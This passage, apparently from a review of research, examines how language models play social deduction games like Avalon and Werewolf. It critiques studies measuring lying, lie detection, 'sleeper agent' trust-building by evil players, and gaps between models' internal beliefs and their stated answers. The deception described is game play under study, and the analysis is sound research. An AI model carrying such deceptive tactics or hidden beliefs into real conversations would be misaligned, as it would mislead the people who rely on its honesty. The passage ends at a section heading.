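With bots in every seat, the good side won 38.2% of 1,000 games. When GPT-3.5 replaced one Servant bot, the good side won 22.2% of games with discussion and 11.1% without. Yet the Servants guessed players' sides correctly 76.0% of the time with GPT-3.5 and discussion, compared with 71.8% for the bots. Light and colleagues conclude that the model could work out identities from discussion but couldn't use them to make good decisions.

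This is plausible but rests on little data. The paper reports 30 games per setting for GPT-3.5, but 30 games can't produce a result of 22.2% or 11.1%. With about 30 games per setting, the 16-point gap between GPT-3.5 with discussion and the bots could be chance. The deductions may also have been easy, because language models wrote the bots' speeches and evil players often revealed that they were evil. In games where GPT-3.5 played every seat, one Assassin proposed a good player for his team and praised that player's "loyalty and dedication to the cause of Evil".

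The Assassin results show how little can be learned from a win rate alone. With discussion, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% of its games as Assassin, slightly more than the bot's 61.8%, but the two won in different ways. The bot won 42.7% of its games through failed quests and 19.1% by naming Merlin, whom it picked at random from the three good players. All of GPT-3.5's wins with discussion came from naming Merlin, probably because the model that spoke for Merlin hid him badly. Without discussion, GPT-3.5 won only 26.7% of its games, 20.0% through failed quests and 6.7% by naming Merlin.

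These results are for a model from 2023, but inference and winning don't improve together in newer work either. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* describes training several families of models to name each player's side from public Avalon transcripts. This training made them more accurate, but training on the outcomes of whole games was unstable. Winning depends on persuasion, voting and the other players as well as on inference, so the result of a game shows little about which skill a model needs to improve.

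### Moving the inference out of the language model

If language models reason poorly from the record, another program can do the reasoning for them. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) motivates this approach with a short puzzle. Alice and Bob fail a quest, and then Carol and Dave fail another. There are only two evil players, so each pair contains one and Eve must be good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters missed this. In the paper's sample answer, a model gives every player a 50% chance of being evil, which is right for everyone except Eve. Larger models could solve the puzzle but had trouble as games got longer.

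The researchers' agent, GRAIL, plays only on the good side in a six-player game with two evil players. The researchers left out Merlin and the Assassin, which makes the game plain Resistance. GRAIL has three parts.

The first is a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities, in this case each player's side, to the evidence about them. One part of the graph enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. A small neural network estimates the probability that each player is evil from the teams, votes and results so far. The researchers trained it on more than 100,000 recorded games without chat, although they found that 2,500 to 5,000 would have been enough. An algorithm called belief propagation then combines this rule and the network's estimates into a number for each player that represents the agent's belief that the player is evil.

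The second part is the language model. It reads the chat and answers, for each player, whether the belief should be higher, lower or the same. The software turns the answer into a starting probability of

$$0.5+\beta,\qquad 0.5-\beta\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.5,$$

where β is a setting that the researchers increase as the game goes on. With β at 0.1, "higher" gives 0.6, which multiplies the odds that the player is evil by 1.5. A player at 40% would move to 50%, other things being equal. The researchers ask for a direction because language models often handle numbers badly.

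The third part is a set of fixed rules for proposing and voting on teams. As leader, GRAIL proposes the players it rates most likely to be good. After the first quest, it approves a team only if every member's estimated probability of being evil is below 0.5. The language model only explains these choices to the other players.

GRAIL's beliefs also differ from the probabilities in the worked example. For each player, the algorithm compares the single most likely assignment in which he is evil with the most likely one in which he is good. After one failed quest, the seven remaining pairs are equally likely by the rules alone, so this comparison would give Alice and Carol 0.5 each instead of 4/7 and 2/7. Any departure from 0.5 has to come from the neural network, so GRAIL relies on what past players tended to do as well as on logic.

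### How much the language model contributes

Four copies of each agent played the good side against two copies of another, with 20 games per pairing. GRAIL and ReCon, an earlier agent built on prompting, both used GPT-4.1. The table shows how often the good team won.

| Good team | Against random play | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
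| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and DeepSeek-R1 won 57, so they performed about equally well. GRAIL's clear advantage is that it generated only about 4,000 tokens per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

GRAIL also helped little when only one player on the team used it. When Rahimirad and colleagues replaced members of a ReCon team with GRAIL agents one at a time, the team's wins rose from eight of 40 games to nine with one GRAIL agent, 17 with two, 26 with three and 27 with four. A single player who reasons well may not be able to persuade the others, and the researchers acknowledge that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning convincingly.

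Tests with smaller models show that GRAIL's strength comes largely from its graph. Using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and no input from the chat, GRAIL still won 75% of its games. When the researchers removed the graph and set the beliefs from the language model's answers alone, results got much worse as the model shrank. The reasoning agent also declined sharply with smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, and GRAIL with the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the reasoning agent even when that agent used a 70-billion-parameter model.

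The language model's readings of the chat did little to improve GRAIL's beliefs in these games, and a small model's readings made them less accurate. With the smallest Llama, giving the chat more weight by raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.76. With the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 at every setting. Yet the largest model was much better at telling from the chat who was evil, with an F1 score of 0.73 compared with 0.47 for the smallest (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is the best score). Since this did not make GRAIL's beliefs more accurate, most of what the largest model noticed must have been in the game record already.

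So GRAIL's wins against other agents are mainly evidence about the graph and the rules for voting, and don't show that the language model could have found the evil players itself. The model could, however, talk in a way that fit decisions it didn't make. With the largest models, 9% of its messages contradicted the facts of the game, compared with 20% of the reasoning agent's. Without the graph, the 405-billion-parameter Llama won less often than the 70-billion-parameter version because it gave in when evil players asked to join the team.

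### GRAIL against people

Rahimirad and colleagues then ran 15 sessions with 44 students. In each game, two people played evil, while one person and three copies of an agent played good. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, in random order, and didn't know that some players were programs. The harness delayed the agents' messages to imitate typing.

The good side won ten of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and four of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The paper calls GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study, but ten wins are weak evidence that it can do so reliably, because a team with an even chance in every game would win at least ten of 15 about 15% of the time.

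More importantly, people never filled all four good seats. We don't know how often such a team would have beaten the same opponents, so the 67% can't show that GRAIL plays better than people. The opponents were also novices. The comparison with o4-mini makes GRAIL look too strong, because the researchers left out DeepSeek-R1, which had been almost as good as GRAIL in the games between agents. They excluded it because its service was slow and unreliable.

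The individual votes are better evidence because each game contains many of them. GRAIL distinguished teams with an evil member from safe ones significantly better than the human players did (p = 0.007). Participants also rated its comments as more helpful than those of the human good players. The people playing evil gave GRAIL 3.88 out of 5 and the human good players 3.57. These raters were GRAIL's opponents and knew who was good, so they could recognise a useful suggestion. But an agent that bases its suggestions on a good calculation will seem helpful even if its language adds nothing.

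The agents' voting power may also have mattered. A team needed four of six votes to go ahead, so the two evil players and the human good player could not approve one without an agent's vote. Three copies of GRAIL apply the same rules to the same record, so they will usually vote alike and can block most bad teams. Three copies of o4-mini had the same power but used it less effectively, probably because they judged the teams less accurately.

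The language model also seems to have helped most in the games with people. Against agents, GRAIL became confident about who was evil by the later rounds. Against people, it could still tell the sides apart but stayed less certain, and taking the chat into account changed its beliefs more. The researchers take this to mean that people deceive better than language models do. To find out what the language model adds, someone could repeat the study with one version that ignores the chat and another that votes as GRAIL does but says only stock phrases.

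### Repeated games with memory

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) tests whether agents that play Avalon together repeatedly learn each other's habits, as people do. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays every seat in all 188 games. After each game, the harness reveals all roles, and each agent writes a short assessment of its own play and a remark about every other player. In the next game, each agent's prompt contains its last three self-assessments and all its past remarks about the others.

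In the main experiment, the same five named agents played 50 games in a row and referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. Eve, for example, preferred to start with Alice and Bob because they had historically played more conservatively. The agents' remarks about a player also depended on the role that player had held. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil.

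Ellawela then counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" over the first 20 games. Alice and Diana had the most, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana, the pair with the better reputation, took 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve took. Excluding the teams that players chose for themselves, the difference was 38%.

It is less clear whether these reputations reflect knowledge about the players. *InMind* (2025) argues that an agent needs to capture how an individual reasons to collaborate with that person. But in this experiment, all five players are the same model with different names and notes. The agents also wrote their remarks after seeing the roles, so "straightforward" may just be how GPT-5.1 describes anyone it knows was good. If the agents wrote their remarks before the reveal, one could check whether they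 had noticed a real difference in behaviour.

The harness also deals new roles at random before every game, so choosing Alice because she was good last time is a mistake. Memory can help only if a player behaves differently when evil and the others recognise the signs. Bob seems to have accounted for this by game 35, when he warned that relying on past games could be a trap if one of the trusted players was now evil.

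Alice may also be popular simply because her name comes first alphabetically, since a model that picks from a list may favour the names at the top. With only two players in each group and a single run of 50 games, this bias could account for part of the difference. Counting Alice's invitations in the games without memory would be an easy way to check.

A separate set of 120 games, with five to ten players, compared agents with and without memory. Across all sizes, the good side won 20 of 60 games with memory and 12 of 60 without. This is consistent with memory helping good players recognise signs of deception, but chance could also produce a gap of this size.

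Ellawela also ran GPT-5.1 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with decisions taking an average of 7.5, 37.5 and 107 seconds. Ellawela looked for evil players who let early quests succeed in order to build trust, a strategy that human players call the sleeper agent. It appeared in none of six games at low effort, five of six at medium and four of six at high.

Six games per setting is a very small sample. At low effort, the strategy appeared in none of the six games but in 36% of other five-player games. (Ellawela gives 27 of 76 games, but the other datasets contain only 70 five-player games, so the 76 probably include these six. If so, the share in the other 70 is 39%.) The combined figure for medium and high effort, 75%, is still well above either figure. Longer reasoning therefore probably makes the strategy more common, though there is no sign that high effort makes it more common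 than medium effort does.

The study gives no win rates for sleeping, so it doesn't show whether the strategy helps evil win. In one game, Eve let the first and third quests succeed before she sabotaged any. After that, evil could win without finding Merlin only if all three of the other quests failed. In return, her record gave the other players less evidence about her role. If an evil player lets the first quest succeed three times out of four, a success lowers the probability that a given member of its two-player team is evil only from 40% to 35%.

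## Measuring lies and beliefs statement by statement

Ellawela's count of sleeper agents in Avalon doesn't show whether they deceived anyone, and neither would their wins. Suppose a Werewolf called Mara claims to be the Seer and says she has checked Tom and found that he is a Werewolf. The others vote out Tom, who is actually an ordinary Villager, and Mara's side wins. Her lie may have persuaded the village, but her side could also have won because her teammate had already built a strong enough case against Tom, or because two Villagers mixed up who had claimed what.

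Researchers have tried two ways of telling such cases apart. One is to label every statement as deceptive or honest and check whether the listeners noticed. The other is to ask another player what she thinks of Mara and Tom just before and just after Mara speaks. If that player already thought Tom was a Werewolf, Mara's claim had little effect on her view.

### How WOLF labels a statement

*WOLF* labels statements. Eight agents play Werewolf, and the harness questions them after each public statement. The speaker reports whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it is in that answer, and which of four kinds of deception it used: leaving something out, distorting a fact, diverting attention, or making something up. The listeners answer the same questions about the speaker and add a suspicion score $s$ from 0 to 1. The harness combines this score with the listener's earlier suspicion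 $D$:

$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,D_{\text{old}}$$

If a listener's score for Mara is 0.4 and the listener rates her latest claim 0.9, her score rises to 0.75. If her next remark is rated 0.2, her score drops to 0.365, lower than where it started. The latest statement always counts for 70%, the one before it for 21% and the one before that for 6%, so a Werewolf can tell one outrageous lie, talk sensibly twice, and lose nearly all the suspicion the lie caused. The paper presents the formula as a way for trust to settle over repeated patterns, but with these weights the score depends mostly on the last two statements.

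*WOLF* uses the labels to score lying and lie detection separately. An agent's production rate is the share of its own statements that it labels deceptive. Its detection score depends on how often its verdicts on other players match the labels those players gave their own statements.

### What the WOLF figures show

The table gives the production rates by role, with the average share of listeners who flagged a statement as deceptive.

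| Role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Listeners who flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 50% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 60% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 62% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 61% |

Villagers have no secret role to protect, yet they reported deceiving almost as often as Werewolves did. The paper attributes this to hedging and cautious omissions. If that is right, the label covers so much ordinary caution that it is a poor measure of lying.

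The figures are also inconsistent. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of Werewolves' turns, while the table lists 324 statements and a rate of 76%. A breakdown by kind of deception covers 710 statements, of which speakers called 40% deceptive. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, ten games would produce 324 statements, but the researchers ran 100 games. Someone could recount the statements from the logs the researchers released, but until then none of these rates is safe to quote as the rate at which language models lie.

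*WOLF* reports a detection precision of about 72%, meaning that 72% of the listeners' flags were correct. This is no better than flagging statements at random, because 1,228 of the 1,711 judgements in its detection counts (also 72%) concerned statements that their speakers had called deceptive. A listener who flagged every statement would have been right 72% of the time overall, whereas the actual listeners were right 52% of the time (57% when recalculated from the counts).

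The suspicion scores are only slightly more informative. Their AUC, the probability that a deceptive statement gets a higher score than an honest one, was between 0.55 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Listeners flagged 58% of omissions, 51% of statements that the speaker called honest and 40% of inventions, which is the opposite of the paper's claim that listeners miss omissions and catch outright inventions. There were only 28 inventions, so this reversed pattern may not hold either.

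Listeners do seem to learn something, since average suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% in the last, while suspicion of Villagers stayed near 45%. But at the end of the game, Villagers' suspicion averaged 46% for Werewolves and 54% for the Seer, their most useful ally. The Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the Villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. Here the statement-level scores do help explain the outcome, because Villagers who can't tell the Seer from a Werewolf are unlikely to win.

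### Who should decide what counts as a lie

A false statement may be a mistake, and only the speaker could know whether it meant to mislead, which is a good reason to ask it. But a language model's answer is also generated text, written from a prompt that includes its role. A model told to conceal its identity may report deception because of that instruction, regardless of what it just said.

*Triadic Werewolf* provides a rough test because it runs on *WOLF*'s code and also has speakers label their own statements. Its Villagers labelled 0–7% of their statements deceptive, compared with 71% in *WOLF*. Villagers have much the same job in both games, so the models or the wording of the questions probably explain most of the difference. The Werewolves labelled 95–100% of their statements deceptive in every round, even though a Werewolf who correctly recalls how someone voted is telling the truth.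 The Doctor hides a role but otherwise has no reason to mislead, and its labels depended on the model. GPT-4.1 reported no deception after the first day, Llama-3.3-70B reported a steady 20–33%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 varied between 0% and 100% from round to round.

Researchers can classify statements by the speaker's role instead of relying on self-reports. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) defines everything a mafia player says as a lie. This method is easy to repeat with any model, but it counts true remarks by mafia players as lies and false claims by villagers as honest.

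*Tells of a Lying Machine* also compares players by role but doesn't call the differences between them lying. It covers 5,404 statements by 12 models in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Its main comparison leaves out every player with a special role, since a Seer talks differently from a Villager whether or not anyone is lying. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty than villagers did. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their dictionary, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 hits per 100 words. One wolf had used the word to make an argument rather than to express emotion, calling two matching reports "too much of a coincidence".

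People who rated 392 of these statements without knowing the roles also noticed differences. For example, they scored wolves 0.42 points higher on a 0–3 scale for explaining themselves too much. Five LLM judges, each shown two labelled examples per side, correctly identified the speaker's side from a single statement in 61–70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. So being a wolf does affect a player's language, but nobody has shown that the effect is specific to false statements.

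The game log records whether Mara is the Seer and whether she checked Tom, so software could check claims like these without anyone's judgment. This would miss omissions and slanted arguments, but it would count plain falsehoods, and researchers could check the speakers' own labels against that count.

### How an accusation moves a listener

The second approach measures how a statement affected the players who heard it. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* starts from 200 finished seven-player games. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 1,224 messages in which one player voices suspicion of another or accuses them outright, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels on 144 of the 150 messages they checked.

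For each message, the software reconstructs what one or two surviving village-side players could see at that moment. The model under test reads this history and rates the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then reads the message and its own earlier ratings, and reports how far its assessment of each player has shifted, again from −3 to +3.

Suppose Ben says that Cara is a wolf, and the listener had trusted Ben and had no opinion of Cara. A typical response would look like this, with the last row added by simple arithmetic:

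| | Ben, the accuser | Cara, the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | −2 | 0 |
| Reported shift | −1 | +1 |
| After the accusation | −3 | +1 |

The listener now suspects Cara and trusts Ben even more. If Ben is a wolf, one sentence has done two jobs for him.

The researchers tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, counting some models twice (with and without reasoning). They also ran a smaller trial with six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the average shift against the accused player.

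| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser's real side | Open-weight models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Village | +0.94 | +0.63 |
| Trusted | Wolf | +0.96 | +0.81 |
| Neutral | Village | +0.71 | +0.35 |
| Neutral | Wolf | +0.53 | +0.05 |
| Distrusted | Village | +0.33 | −0.46 |
| Distrusted | Wolf | +0.14 | −0.62 |

The open-weight models shifted against the accused whoever made the accusation, though less when they distrusted the accuser. Larger models responded better to accusations from wolves they distrusted. The smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters, still shifted by 0.30 against the accused and trusted the wolf more afterwards. Models with at least 30 billion parameters shifted slightly in favour of the accused and became more suspicious of the wolf.

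The commercial models treated an accusation from a player they distrusted as a point in the accused player's favour. When they were neutral about the accuser, they responded differently to wolves and villagers, so they may have noticed something in the accusation itself. But when they trusted the accuser, even these models changed their beliefs at least as much if the accuser was a wolf as if the accuser was a villager.

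The paper describes this as a failure to consider that a trusted accuser may be mistaken or deceptive. That criticism is partly unfair, because a listener who believes that Ben is on her side has a reason to take his word about Cara, and she can't know that he is a wolf. If she is wrong, her mistake may lie in how she came to trust him. It is more worrying that true and false accusations had nearly the same effect. When the open-weight models trusted an accuser who really was on the village side, true accusations moved them by 0.94 and false ones by 0.96.

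The study lacks a standard for how large the shift should be. A Seer reporting a check should produce a large shift, while a Villager acting on a hunch knows no more than the listener. The game logs could supply this standard, because they show how often accusations by players the listener trusted were right.

### A player who wants to look guilty

In ordinary Werewolf, an agent can do well by always voting for whoever looks guiltiest. A high score therefore can't show whether the agent reasoned about the other players' goals or just reacted to hesitation and evasive answers.

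In *Triadic Werewolf*, suspecting a player is not always a reason to vote against him, because one player, the Jester, wins by being voted out. The six Villagers, the Doctor and the two Werewolves all lose if he wins. A player who looks guilty may be a Werewolf or the Jester, and the village should vote out only the Werewolf. The Werewolves know each other, so they know that anyone else who looks guilty is either the Jester or a wrongly suspected Villager, and joining the vote against him could lose them the game.

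Across all 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the Villagers 37% and the Werewolves 8%. The abstract's figure of 60–70% for the Jester leaves out two of the six sets of ten games, in which he won 30% and 40%. To test whether the Jester caused the village's losses, the researchers replaced him with another Villager and had GPT-4.1 play again. The village won all 11 games, compared with 35% of a matched set with the Jester.

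Even a village that could pick out all three deceivers, but couldn't tell them apart, would remove both Werewolves before the Jester only a third of the time. GPT-4.1's villages never did this in the 20 games of the main experiment. They won six games, all after the Werewolves had killed the Jester at night. In 13 others, the Werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day, and the Werewolves won the remaining game. Every role except the Jester had a prompt warning against voting someone out just for looking suspicious. The Jester had the same name in all these games, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers shuffled the names.

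The first-day votes are the best evidence that agents followed the cue and ignored the incentive. The night kills are less clear evidence. The paper counts them as self-sabotage because they use up a kill, but a dead Jester can't be voted out, so a Werewolf who understood the danger might choose to kill him.

It is also unclear whether better reasoning could have saved the Villagers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts afterwards, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four roles. The paper concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes the Jester from a Werewolf. If so, bad luck explains the Villagers' votes as much as poor reasoning does. But one model's failure to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and testing human readers on the same transcripts could settle the question. The Werewolves have less of an excuse,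 because they could rule out their partner and be wary of anyone else who looked guilty.

### Do agents act on beliefs?

Measuring a belief helps explain a vote only if the belief influences the vote. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* compares beliefs with votes in nine-player Werewolf, with one DeepSeek model in every seat. Separate software calculates each player's beliefs from public events and the player's private information, instead of relying on the model's own statements. The harness then shows the player a summary, such as a list of top suspects.

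The software treats each event as evidence of a certain weight $w$, pointing in a direction $d$, from a source with credibility $c$. It adds the product to the log-odds of the current belief $b$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{new}})=\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{old}})+w\cdot d\cdot c$$

Suppose a player has a 30% probability of being a Werewolf, and someone makes an accusation against him with $w\cdot d=1$. The accusation raises the probability to 49% with a credibility of 0.8, but only to 34% with a credibility of 0.2. The researchers set the weights by hand, so these numbers are reasonable scores for tracking suspicion rather than correct probabilities.

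Players' actions matched the software's top suspect only about 21% of the time. This doesn't necessarily show a wide gap between belief and action, because the figure includes the Werewolves, whose lists naturally put their own teammates at the top. The match rate was 9% when only the Werewolves received beliefs and 37% when only the good side did. The good players may have had good reason not to follow the list more often, since in that version its top suspect was a real Werewolf only 49% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for a random pick. In a separate test, pushing players harder to follow the list raised the match rate from 25% to 28% but didn't improve the good side's results.

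Yet the beliefs seemed to help. Across 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds, the good side won 20.5% of games without them and 39.0% with them. The Witch, who can kill one player with a potion, poisoned someone on her own side in 22 games without beliefs and in four with them.

It isn't clear why the lists helped the good side. If they helped good players find Werewolves, giving them to the good side alone should have produced most of the gain. But that raised the good side's win rate only to 25.3%, while giving them to the Werewolves alone raised it to 31.3%. With 150 games each, the order of those two results could be chance. A repeat of the full version under heavier server load reached only 30.0% in 100 games, so the 39.0% may also be partly luck. The extra section in the prompt may make agents more cautious, whatever it contains. The researchers propose a good test of this,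 which is to show players shuffled beliefs in the same format.

### What a stated belief is worth

Asking agents what they believe may also change the course of the game, and their answers may have little connection to what they do.

*WOLF* is exposed to the first problem because it asks its questions during play, and the resulting suspicion scores can influence later decisions. Rating everyone's honesty after every sentence may well make players more suspicious, which could be one reason honest roles drew so many flags. The researchers acknowledge that the self-assessment prompts may affect behaviour. The belief-shift study avoids this by asking only after the games are over, but the models it tests never vote, so it can't show whether a one-point shift would have changed a vote. Showing a model its earlier rating may also keep its answers close to that rating. To measure both beliefs and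 votes, a benchmark could put its questions to a copy of the agent and keep the answers out of the game.

The second problem is harder to avoid. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared three open-weight models' answers about hidden facts with the information in their internal states. They trained linear probes, simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact from a language model's internal activity just before it acts. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks, including identifying the Chameleon in the game of that name. The exception was the game's secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method.

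A model can therefore contain better information about who is lying than it reports when asked, though it may not use that information. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to predict the truth, so their term "internal belief" means whatever a simple probe can recover. They calculate that acting optimally on these beliefs would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

Stated beliefs don't predict actions well either. In games with hidden information, *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asks models for a belief after they choose each action, so the question can't influence that choice, and checks whether the action was the best response to that belief. Where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, actions matched stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance for Qwen and 17 points more often for Mistral, but 4 points less often for OLMo.

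Other studies find a closer connection between agents' beliefs or attitudes and their actions. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the beliefs about the opponent that researchers read from a model's reasoning were associated with its final action in most games. Agents in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) rarely acted against their attitudes when dividing a sum of money. Those told to be greedy chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games. But the prompt assigned them this attitude, and an assigned attitude is much easier to act on than a conclusion about who is lying.

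A correlation between belief and action also doesn't show that the belief caused the action, since both may come from the same reading of the game. Testing this requires changing the belief and checking whether the action changes too. Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal states to push them towards a particular belief, but this changed the models' choices only weakly. Stating the belief in the prompt affected their choices more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

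## Comparing models with human players

Apart from Sotopia's human conversations and the Avalon games with students, the scores so far mostly compare models with each other or with simple programs. The Elo ratings can't show how well a model would play against people, because they reflect only the gaps between models, which could be the same whether every model plays worse than a beginner or better than any human. *Hidden in Plain Text* makes the same objection to the ratings in *Werewolf Arena*.

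Researchers have compared models with human players in three ways. They put people and models in the same game, compare transcripts of human and model games, or stop a recorded human game and ask a model what it would do next.

### Seating models with people

Games that mix models and people give the most direct comparison, because both face the same opponents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test in Werewolf, where an agent combining GPT-4 with a reward-based method of choosing actions won as often as people did in the Werewolf role. The players spoke in turns, which *Hidden in Plain Text* suggests may favour language models.

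Mixed games are also slow to run. Suppose a model wins 60% of its games in a seat where people win 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need nearly 400 games with the model and as many with a person in its place. The Avalon study had 15 games per agent. Most comparisons therefore use existing records of human games.

### Guessing the mafia from transcripts

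*Hidden in Plain Text* uses Mafia, also known as Werewolf. Ten copies of GPT-4o play, two as mafia and eight as bystanders. They have two and a half minutes to talk each day before they vote someone out, and the mafia can confer for a minute at night. Instead of giving agents fixed turns, the harness repeatedly prompts each one to choose between sending a message and waiting, and the agent writes a message only if it chooses to send. At first the harness used the word "vote" for both the daytime elimination and the night kill, and one mafia agent thought it was still daytime during the night. The researchers changed the words to "lynch" and "kill".

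The human games come from an earlier study that recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers dropped 16 of its 44 games because of technical problems or players who didn't vote. For each day of the 35 model games and the 28 remaining human games, GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcript up to that day, without the roles of eliminated players, and named two suspects.

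| Transcript up to | One or both mafia found: model games | One or both mafia found: human games | Both found: model games | Both found: human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% | 0% | 11% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% | 9% | 11% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% | 13% | 17% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% | 22% | 13% |
| Average | 52% | 59% | 8% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% | 2% | 3% |

The paper infers that GPT-4o deceives better than people because its mafia players were harder to detect, but the difference is small. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, which makes a random guess more likely to be right. The detector beat random guessing by 18 points on human games and 14.5 on model games, a gap of less than four points. The averages also count the same game up to four times. On day 1, where the gap is widest, the detector found at least one mafia player in 11 of 35 model games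 and 13 of 28 human games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper calls the result consistent across days, but it reverses on day 4, which only 17 games reached.

Even a large gap wouldn't necessarily mean that models lie better than people. The detector has to tell mafia from bystanders, so bystanders who look guilty can hide the mafia as well as skilful lying can. In one game between models, it identified Ronny, a bystander, as mafia, partly for subtly suggesting that other players were steering the conversation. The paper's explanation is that the mafia acted like bystanders, but a bystander acting like mafia could explain the mistake equally well. Ten copies of one model also tend to write alike whatever their roles, which hides the mafia even if they don't try to blend in.

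The model games also contained far more text than the human games, roughly 29,500 words per game against 430. A model game averaged 269 messages of 110 words, and a human game 73 messages of six words. The researchers argue that length can't have overwhelmed the detector, because it did better as it saw more days. But later days also add votes and deaths, which help the detector however long the speeches are. With days lasting two and a half minutes, the agents produced their 29,500 words in about eight minutes of daytime play. Nobody could have read them at that speed, so the agents could not have played this way with people.

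A fairer test would summarise every player's claims and votes at the same length in both sets of games and rerun the detector. If the gap remained, verbosity would not explain it. Ruling out the bystanders' behaviour as well would require having GPT-4o play as mafia in a game with human players.

### An answer key from televised games

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses much more experienced players. Its dataset, WereBench, contains more than 80 Werewolf games from the television show *Panda Kill*, with 48 players and 15 variants of the rules. Annotators matched each speech to its speaker and reconstructed the votes and night actions. The recordings run to more than 100 hours. The paper also reports 32.4 million tokens of speech, which looks like a mistake, since over 100 hours that would average 5,400 tokens a minute.

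The evaluation built on these games, WereAlign, takes its answers from the most valuable player on the winning side.

1. Annotators mark a decisive moment in that player's game.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a question from the player's point of view. It tests one of five skills: inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, choosing a persuasive statement, or weighing alternatives.
3. Annotators describe what the player said or did next in general terms, and this becomes the right answer.
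4. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes wrong answers, which people check. Some would be right if a player had a different role or a clue were missing. Others follow from a common error, such as trusting someone for being friendly.

In one game, player 7 is a wolf who claims to be the Guard, a village role. The rules let a wolf give himself up, which ends the day at once. Player 7 also has a special power that will let him kill twice a night when his partners are gone. He argues aloud that he must be innocent, because if he were the wolf with this power, player 4 could give himself up now and the wolves would win. The argument is a coded order for player 4 to do that. In the multiple-choice question based on this game, the right answer describes this plan, while one of the wrong answers has player 7 demand the sacrifice openly. The question's context includes the speech, so the model only has to decode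 the plan, which is easier than inventing it.

Two further tasks test decisions. In one, the model casts a vote, which counts as correct if it matches the human player's. In the other, the model names the players on the opposing side, and the researchers check its answer against the true roles. The table shows scores for seven of the 15 models, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Speech questions | Same vote | Opponents identified |
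|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.603 | 0.539 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.488 | 0.552 | 0.575 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 0.50 on the speech questions, but each question has nine options, so guessing would score only 0.11. GPT-5-nano, which the paper describes as close to random, scored nearly three times the guessing score. The results include no human score. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be level with other *Panda Kill* players if they averaged 0.70 on the same questions, but far below them if they averaged 0.95.

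Gemini 2.5 Pro also had an advantage, since it wrote the questions and the wrong answers. It led the speech questions by more than ten points, but came second on votes and fifth on identifying opponents, where it hadn't written any options. It may be better at interpreting speeches than at acting on them, but a rerun with wrong answers written by another model would show how much of its lead remains.

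Song and colleagues also tested whether rhetoric misled the models by rewriting the speeches as neutral summaries. Decision scores rose by about 7% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that the original wording had made their decisions worse. Scores for three of the other four models changed little, and GPT-5-nano's fell slightly.

### Whether the winner's move is the right answer

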